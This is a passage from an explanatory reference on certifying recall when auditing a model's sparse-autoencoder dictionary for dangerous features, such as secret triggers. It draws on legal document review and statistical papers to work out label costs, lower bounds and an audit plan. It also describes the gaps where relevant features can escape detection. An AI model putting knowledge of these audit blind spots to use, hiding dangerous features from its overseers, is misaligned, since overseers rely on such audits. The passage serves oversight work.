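Guha and colleagues' collection covers 24 cases and a model agreement from the Department of Justice. Recall estimates or targets appear in at least seven of the cases, including *Broiler Chicken*, the peanut farmers' case, *Diisocyanates* and *Epic v. Apple*. A protocol in litigation over the blood-pressure drug valsartan required 80% recall, and one in a case against LG Electronics required 75%. None of the descriptions gives the recall that a review achieved.

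The collection is not a random sample of lawsuits, and parties may have exchanged results that never reached the public record. In an antitrust case against airlines where the estimates did become public, a validation sample put recall at 85% and precision at 58%. The plaintiffs then received 3.5 million documents, of which only 16.7% were responsive, so the precision estimate was more than three times the actual figure. This error gives little reason to trust the recall estimate, though it doesn't show that the recall estimate was wrong.

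Courts have therefore tested procedures and arguments much more often than results. A court's approval of a protocol is good evidence that lawyers can carry it out and that a judge considers it fair, but poor evidence that reviews using it find 70% or 80% of the relevant documents.

### An opponent and a developer

The parties exposed many of these weaknesses because they stood to gain from it. Epic objected to the iTunes emails because a flattering average would have helped Apple. The earplug plaintiffs disputed the elusion sample because a higher count could bring them more documents. An opponent also pays its own expert, and a judge can settle disputed labels.

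This incentive can also distort the measurement. A party that wants more documents benefits from calling borderline ones relevant, and it can demand further checks to raise its opponent's costs. The joint batches in the earplug case limited both problems because each side had to defend its labels and the court made the final decision.

Unlike a company hiding evidence, a developer auditing its own model has good reasons to find a dangerous feature before it harms customers. But a finding may delay a release, and the developer usually chooses the definition of relevance, the ranking, the stopping point and the labels. Each close decision could favour finishing on time even if everyone involved is honest.

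Outsiders would also struggle to meet the standard in *Schulte*. A plaintiff may discover a missing email because the recipient kept a copy, but a feature has no copy outside the company. Without access to the dictionary, an outsider might be unable to identify a specific deficiency until the model caused harm.

Outside assessors could act as the opponent if the company let them sample unread features. The company could also create an internal opponent by rewarding a second team for finding relevant features that the first team missed. That reward would give the second team a reason to exaggerate, so someone independent of both teams would need to label the disputed features blind, using a definition both teams accepted before the review began.

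## Ten million features: how many labels a recall guarantee costs

An outside assessor or a second team could check a developer's review by sampling the features it left unread. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) work out how many labels such a check needs when an automatic rule chooses the items that people review. Their examples are sentences about diversity in company reports and passages that a search tool retrieves for a language model. No later step can recover a relevant sentence or passage that the rule leaves out. The proofs assume nothing about what the items are, so they also apply to features.

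Suppose a dictionary has 10 million features. A team has read the top 10,000 in its ranking and found 200 relevant ones. The other 9,990,000 features form the unreviewed pool. The calculations below use these invented numbers.

### Why the labels from a review cannot show what it missed

The team already has 10,000 labels, and it would be convenient to estimate the number of misses from those. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that this is impossible without further assumptions:

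1. Take any method that uses only the team's labels, the ranking and unlabelled data, and returns an upper limit on the number of missed features. Suppose the limit is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the pool contains.
2. Imagine two dictionaries that are identical in everything the method uses. In one, no feature in the pool is relevant. In the other, every feature in the pool is relevant.
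3. The method has the same information about both dictionaries, so it returns the same limit for both.
4. For the second dictionary, the only correct limit is 9,990,000, so the method must return that number at least 95% of the time.
5. It must therefore do the same for the first dictionary, where the team missed nothing.

The team knew before it started that it could not have missed more features than the pool contains, so the method adds nothing.

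The argument works just as well if only 1,000 of the 9,990,000 features in the second dictionary's pool are relevant, rather than all of them. The method can't rule out those 1,000 unless we assume that the ranking would have placed some of them near the top. Stopping rules that extend the discovery curve or add up a classifier's probabilities depend on assumptions of this kind.

### Why choosing the labels cleverly saves little

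The team therefore has to label features from the pool. The simplest audit draws n of the N₀ features in the pool at random and passes the review if none is relevant. As in the hypergeometric test for medical reviews, the chance that the sample misses all of m relevant features is at most (1 − n ÷ N₀)ᵐ. Setting this to 5% gives the sample size for 95% confidence:

n = N₀ × (1 − 0.05^(1/m))

Unless m is very small, this is about 3 × N₀ ÷ m. A cleverer audit might choose each feature in the light of the labels so far, and stop when it had enough evidence. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum that applies even to these audits. Let δ be the highest acceptable chance of passing a review that missed m or more features, and β the highest acceptable chance of failing a review that missed none. The proof goes like this:

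1. Run the audit on a pool with no relevant features. It labels T features on average and passes with probability at least 1 − β.
2. Choose m features in the pool at random, make them relevant, and run the audit again with the same random choices.
3. Until the audit reaches one of these m features, every label is the same as before, so it makes the same choices. If it never reaches one, it passes again.
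4. The chance that it reaches at least one is no more than m × T ÷ N₀.
5. The audit therefore passes a bad review with probability at least 1 − β − m × T ÷ N₀. This must not exceed δ, so T ≥ (1 − β − δ) × N₀ ÷ m.

With β and δ both at 5%, the minimum is 0.9 × N₀ ÷ m, compared with about 3 × N₀ ÷ m for the simple audit, so even the best design could save only about two thirds of the labels. The theorem applies to audits that must work however the relevant features are scattered through the pool. A team that assumes most of them are near the top could use fewer labels, but its guarantee would depend on that assumption.

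### The price for ten million features

To certify 95% recall, the team has to show that it missed at most 10 relevant features, since 200 ÷ 210 is 95.2% and 200 ÷ 211 is 94.8%. This means ruling out m = 11. For 80% recall, it can miss 50 and must rule out m = 51. The table shows how many labels the simple audit needs at 95% confidence when the sample contains no relevant feature. The last column shows the theoretical minimum when β and δ are both 5%.

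| Recall target | Misses allowed | Labels needed | Hours at one minute each | Minimum for any valid audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 2,380,000 | 39,700 | 817,000 |
| 90% | 22 | 1,220,000 | 20,300 | 391,000 |
| 80% | 50 | 570,000 | 9,500 | 176,000 |
| 70% | 85 | 342,000 | 5,700 | 105,000 |
| 50% | 200 | 148,000 | 2,500 | 45,000 |

Certifying 95% recall would require reading almost a quarter of the dictionary. If relevance depends on what a feature causes, labeling takes even longer because it requires steering runs. At 40 to 90 minutes per run, as in the experiments by Vetter and colleagues on small models, reaching the 80% target would take one GPU between 43 and 98 years.

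A sample of the size courts use would be far too small to certify useful recall here. The *Broiler Chicken* order requires a sample of 2,000 unread documents. If the team labelled 2,000 features from the pool and found none relevant, about 15,000 relevant features could still remain. The certified recall would be 200 ÷ 15,200, or about 1%.

The method needs far fewer labels in Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's own worked example. A rule selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. An auditor labels 500 of the selected sentences and finds 100 relevant, then labels 300 of the others and finds none. These 800 labels are enough to certify at least 85% recall, because they show that the rule has selected at least 4,983 relevant sentences and missed at most 853. Fewer labels are needed because the pool of 70,000 unselected sentences is only about 14 times as large as the number of relevant sentences known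 to be selected, while the pool in the feature example is about 50,000 times as large as the number found.

Estimating recall directly would take even more labels. Lawyers usually want a margin of error of five percentage points, which requires about 400 randomly sampled relevant documents (Dimm, 2017, *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*). To find them, reviewers must label about 400 ÷ prevalence documents. If one feature in 50,000 is relevant, that comes to 20 million labels, twice the size of the dictionary. The dictionary would also contain only 200 relevant features, too few for the sample. The rule that Lewis and colleagues certified for legal review needs only 14 sampled relevant items for 80% recall, but finding 14 at that prevalence would still take about 700,000 labels.

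### Good reviews that fail

Many good reviews would also fail an audit that allows no hits. If the team had missed only 12 features, its true recall would be 94%, yet a sample of 570,000 would contain at least one of the 12 about half the time. A single hit would raise the upper limit on missed features from 50 to 81 and lower the certified recall from 80% to 71%. Dimm found the same problem in a test for 70% recall, which a review was more likely to fail than pass unless its true recall exceeded 94%.

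The team could decide in advance to allow one hit. This would raise the chance of passing in the example from 49% to 71%, but the sample would grow to about 896,000. Dimm's solution starts with 25 randomly sampled relevant documents and accepts or rejects the review at once if the result is clear. If not, it enlarges the sample to 50, 100, 200 and finally 400. This saves a lot of work in ordinary lawsuits, but finding the first 25 relevant features here would take about 1.25 million labels.

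Dimm also objects to sampling only the pool. When one relevant item decides the outcome, a reviewer can change the result by calling a borderline item irrelevant. In a sample from the whole collection, a stricter view of relevance would affect the found items as well as the missed ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari defend sampling only the pool as more efficient, since labels from outside it give no information about misses. Mixing reviewed features into the sample and labelling everything blind, as in the *Broiler Chicken* order for documents, would address much of Dimm's concern with little extra labelling.

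Whether the team should do an audit at all depends on its goal. If 50 relevant features remained in the pool, a random sample of 570,000 would contain about three of them. Reading the next 570,000 features in ranked order would probably find many more, provided the ranking still works below the first 10,000. Further review is therefore the better use of time for a team that mainly wants to find dangers, but only the random sample can support a claim about what remains.

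### Merging near-duplicates

If a dictionary contains many copies of the same feature, the team could group the copies and label one from each group. The savings would be limited because grouping also reduces the number of relevant items found. Suppose every feature has exactly one duplicate. Merging leaves 5 million groups, of which the team has reviewed 5,000 and found 100 relevant. Certifying 80% recall then takes about 544,000 labels instead of 570,000, a saving of about 5%. Certifying 95% recall takes about 1.96 million instead of 2.38 million, a saving of about 18%. Merging saves more only if irrelevant features have more duplicates than relevant ones.

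There may also be few close copies to merge. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) compares feature directions in dictionaries for a small Gemma 2 model using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In some of the dictionaries, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. In one of these, which had 262,000 features, every such neighbour was dead.

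A looser threshold would merge more features, including some that differ. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe two features with a similarity of 0.74. One was active 316 times on words such as "the" and the other 57 times on possessives such as "whose", but they were active together only seven times. Among pairs with similar directions, an average of 21.5% were active in largely separate places. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have the same direction and never be active together, or have directions at right angles and always be active together. Such extremes may be uncommon. Leask and colleagues found that, for pairs with a similarity above 0.5 in two small GPT-2 dictionaries, similarity of direction explained 87% of the variation in similarity of activation.

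Whether to merge the features for "the" and "whose" depends on how the team defines relevance. Adding either feature's direction changed the model's output in nearly the same way, so the two are duplicates if relevance means what a feature causes. If relevance means when a feature becomes active, as it might for a team building a monitor, merging them would hide one of the two contexts.

### Machine labels checked by people

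A language model could label the sample, leaving people to check only the features it flags. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to allow for the relevant items that an imperfect labeller misses. If the labeller recognises each relevant item with probability at least s, the limit becomes:

misses ≤ N₀ × U ÷ s

Here U is the usual upper limit on the share of the pool that the labeller would mark relevant. The sample must therefore grow by a factor of 1 ÷ s. Suppose the model recognises 90% of relevant features, and the people who check its flags recognise 90% of those. Then s is 0.81, and the audit for 80% recall needs about 704,000 features instead of 570,000. If the model also flags 5% of irrelevant features, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with medical abstracts, people must read about 35,000 of the 704,000. That would take roughly 590 hours, compared with 9,500 for reading all 570,000, and would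 save far more time than merging does.

The formula's weak point is s, because it requires every relevant feature to have at least this chance of recognition and the labeller's errors to be independent. Taken literally, the formula would certify 80% recall even if a model that recognises only 6% of relevant features labelled the whole pool and flagged nothing, because the model would be unlikely to miss every one of 51 relevant features. But if the model never recognises one kind of relevant feature, the true s is zero and the guarantee doesn't hold.

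A team could estimate s on features it already knows are relevant, including planted ones, but the estimate would probably be too high for features nobody has found.

Human labellers also miss relevant items, and *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes evidence that they miss more when such items are rare. In its experiment on a medical crowdsourcing platform, 20% of the unlabelled cases were positive, and labellers received feedback on cases with known answers, of which either 20% or 50% were positive. The paper recommends adjusting the share of positives in this feedback and asking for probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. A feature audit could mix known relevant features into the work, which would keep labellers alert and help measure s.

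The team might hope to avoid checking the flags and correct the machine's results statistically instead. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this kind of correction, which uses error rates measured on examples that people have also labelled. If q is the share of items the machine flags and a is the share of irrelevant items it flags by mistake, then:

true prevalence = (q − a) ÷ (s − a)

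This is impractical when relevant features are so rare. If s is 90%, a is 5% and one feature in 50,000 is relevant, the machine would flag 5.0017% of features, compared with 5% if none were relevant. To tell these apart, the team would have to know the false-alarm rate to within about a thousandth of a percentage point.

Such corrections often save few labels even when positives are common. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested 56 pairings in which one model judged another's exam answers. They compared how many human labels it took to measure the judge's errors with how many it took to check a random sample of answers directly. Using the judge took fewer labels in only six pairings on one exam and in none on the other.

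### Sampling features by how often they activate

The team could weight features by how much they activate instead of counting them all equally. It would add up each unread feature's activation over a large body of text and draw features with probability proportional to these totals. If 299 draws produced no relevant feature, the team could be 95% confident that relevant features account for less than 1% of the pool's activation on that text, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. At one minute per label, this would take at most five hours, and might take less because the team would label very active features only once even if it drew them repeatedly. In the dictionaries Zhang and Wang examined, which had between 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten most frequent features typically accounted for 7.8% of the activation.

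This is the only full guarantee here that a small team could easily obtain. If the text consists of real conversations with users, it puts an upper limit on how much of the pool's ordinary activity involves the dangers the team has defined. But 299 draws have only about a 0.003% chance of including a feature with one ten-millionth of the activation.

The remaining 1% could also contain many features. The 2025 study of Gemma dictionaries found that activation frequency falls with rank as a power law, with an exponent of 0.74 in one dictionary and 0.57 in another. If a dictionary of 10 million features followed either curve across all ranks, and all features were equally strong when active, the least active 230,000 to 380,000 features would account for 1% of the total activation, and they could include every feature for a secret trigger or a rare weapon.

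Very active features may also be slightly harder to label. Zhang and Wang had a language model use each feature's explanation to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the feature. The model was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest average share of activation, and 64.1% for the rest.

### Trusting the ranking's scores

The team would need the fewest labels if it assumed that relevant features become rarer further down the ranking. If none ranked below 100,000, the team would only have to audit the 90,000 features just below its cut-off, which would take about 5,100 labels for 80% recall or 21,500 for 95%. The whole reduction in labels depends on that assumption, and to test it the team would have to sample the other 9.9 million features. Even if it labelled 2,000 of those and found none relevant, there could still be nearly 15,000 relevant ones among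 them.

Scores can guide the sampling without weakening the guarantee. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest dividing the pool into groups by score, sampling each group at random, and adding up the groups' limits on misses. The scores need not be accurate probabilities, because the guarantee comes from random sampling within each group. Choi and colleagues used the same principle to estimate a model's exam accuracy from 200 human labels, grouping the answers by the model's confidence, which was often misplaced. The typical error was 2.5 percentage points when each group received labels in proportion to its size, and 4.6 when every group received the same number. For features, reviewers could sample more heavily where misses seem likely. But the low-scoring groups contain most of the pool, so a guarantee for the whole pool would still require a large sample from them.

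Adaptive methods rely more heavily on scores. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) choose each item to label according to how uncertain a model is about it, update the model, and correct for the unequal chances of selection. The resulting prevalence estimate is correct on average for any sample size, but its confidence intervals are only approximate for finite samples, and the researchers had to correct a variance estimate that was sometimes too small. This problem would be worse when relevant features are rare. If the sample contained no relevant features and the model had given every sampled feature a probability near zero, the model's errors would look tiny and the interval would be narrow, even if 1,000 relevant features remained outside the sample.

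### Accepting a weaker claim

The team could also lower its target to 50% recall, which takes about 148,000 labels to certify, a quarter of the number for 80%. But it could then say only that it had found at least as many relevant features as it had missed, which is poor evidence that a model is safe.

Widening the definition of relevance reduces the number of labels the audit needs, but the audit then certifies recall for a category that matters less. If 2,000 of the 10,000 reviewed features counted as relevant, perhaps because the team included every mention of crime, the team could miss 105 others and still have 95% recall. The audit would need 278,000 labels rather than 2.38 million.

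### Why the audit needs fresh labels

All these guarantees require the team to fix its ranking and cut-off before anyone looks at the audit labels. Suppose the team samples 570,000 features, 5.7% of the pool, and finds five relevant ones. The pool then probably contains about 88 relevant features. The team adds the five to its training data, and the new ranking moves them into the top 10,000 but brings in no other relevant features.

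The old sample now contains no relevant features below the cut-off, but only because the team removed the ones it found there. It had not done the same for features outside the sample. If the team applied the formula to the old sample again, it would certify that at most 50 relevant features remained below the cut-off, when the true number was probably about 83.

Even if a team learns only that its ranking failed an audit, changing the ranking in response makes the new one depend on the old labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore separate design labels, which a team may use freely to build and adjust the ranking, from certification labels, which it may use only once. After a failed audit, the certification labels become design labels, and the next audit needs a new sample.

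A team that expects to need two attempts can plan for them by allowing each a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%. Each attempt at 80% recall would then take about 697,000 labels rather than 570,000.

### Testing several cut-offs without a penalty

The team may not know in advance how far down the ranking people should read. Suppose it is considering cut-offs at 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000, and wants to miss no more than 50 relevant features. If it certified each cut-off separately, it would have to split the 5% chance of error among the three, raising the sample from 570,000 features to about 771,000.

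Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari avoid this penalty by testing the cut-offs in a fixed order, starting with the deepest. The team tests 50,000 first, then 20,000, then 10,000, stopping at the first failure and using the last cut-off that passed. Each test can have the full 5% chance of error, and all three can use the same sample.

This works because a shallower cut-off can never miss fewer features than a deeper one, so if one cut-off misses more than 50, every shallower one does too. The team can choose a bad cut-off only if the first bad one it tests passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. If that cut-off fails, the team stops before testing the shallower ones.

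For example, the team could draw one random sample from all the features ranked below 10,000. If the only relevant feature in the sample ranked 14,000th, the cut-offs at 50,000 and 20,000 would pass and the one at 10,000 would fail. People would then read the first 20,000 features. If they found 210 relevant ones, certified recall would be 210 ÷ (210 + 50), or 81%. The team must set the cut-offs and the limit of 50 before it sees any labels, and it can't reuse the results to test a different limit.

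### An audit plan for features

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a general recipe for such audits. The version below is this reference's own untested application of it to features. It assumes a budget of 10,000 labels, or about 167 hours of reading.

1. **Define a relevant feature.** Decide whether relevance means topic or effect, and whether near-duplicates count separately. Write down examples of borderline cases.
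2. **Build the ranking.** Use any labels, planted features or scores that help. Then fix the dictionary, the ranking and the cut-off, and give a copy to someone outside the team.
3. **Choose the claims before sampling.** The budget is too small to certify high recall over all features. It can support one claim about activation and another about the number of features, each with a 2.5% chance of error.
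4. **Draw two samples from the pool.** Make 3,700 draws weighted by activation on real conversations, and draw 6,300 features with equal probability.
5. **Prepare the labelling.** Mix in reviewed features and known relevant ones, and hide every feature's rank, score and source. The known relevant features allow an estimate of the labellers' sensitivity. If a language model labels first, people should check everything it flags and a random sample of what it rejects.
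6. **Calculate the limits.** If neither sample contains a relevant feature, relevant features account for less than 0.1% of the pool's activation on those conversations, and at most about 5,850 remain in the pool. Divide both limits by the labellers' sensitivity, and allow for the uncertainty in that estimate when stating the overall confidence.
7. **Respond to any hits.** Recalculate the limits with the hits included, and search for similar features. If the ranking changes as a result, draw a new sample before making another claim.
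8. **Publish the inputs as well as the result.** These include the definition, the size of the pool, both sample sizes, the number of hits, the text used to measure activation, and the evidence for the labellers' sensitivity.

With 200 relevant features found and up to 5,850 missed, this audit would certify only 3% recall. It would support a much stronger claim about activation, but only for features that are active in ordinary use. To also certify 80% recall over all features, a team could keep the same plan but would need a random sample of at least 570,000 features.
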